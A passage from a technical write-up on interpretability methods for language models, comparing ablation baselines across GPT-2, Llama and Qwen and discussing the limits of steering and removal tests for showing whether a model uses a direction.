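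| Model | No change | Overall average | Average for the position | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 3.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.59 |

In Llama, all the damage came from losing a value that depends on the token's position, such as the extreme value at the first token. A researcher who saw only the rise from 2.60 to 4.61 might have concluded that the component carried vital information about the text. In Qwen, position explains only part of the damage. H-Probes, which also used Qwen models, set the removed components to zero and so also deleted their averages. Repeating its experiment with position averages instead of zeros would show how much of the effect depends on the tree.

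Steering can also have side effects that look like evidence that the model uses the direction. When Sadeghi and Becker steered towards "I don't know" on questions where the three models had given unstable wrong answers, the mean difference raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Most of the effect was therefore specific to the mean difference, but some of the unstable answers changed after a push in almost any direction.

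An intervention that has no effect is just as hard to interpret. If a later layer responds whenever either of two copies of a property is present, removing one copy changes nothing, even though the network uses both. Removal methods based on linear classifiers can also leave behind non-linearly encoded information about the property that later layers still use.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes a further limit of steering tests. At the end of the model, a matrix W turns the activation h into output scores Wh. Adding a vector δ to h changes the scores by Wδ, which can be close to zero even if δ is large. At the last layer, the direction of such a δ barely affects the prediction of the next token. At an earlier layer, the model could still use that direction many tokens later, for example by reading the sentiment stored at a comma when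 it writes its verdict on a film. A steering test that measures only the token after the comma would miss this effect.
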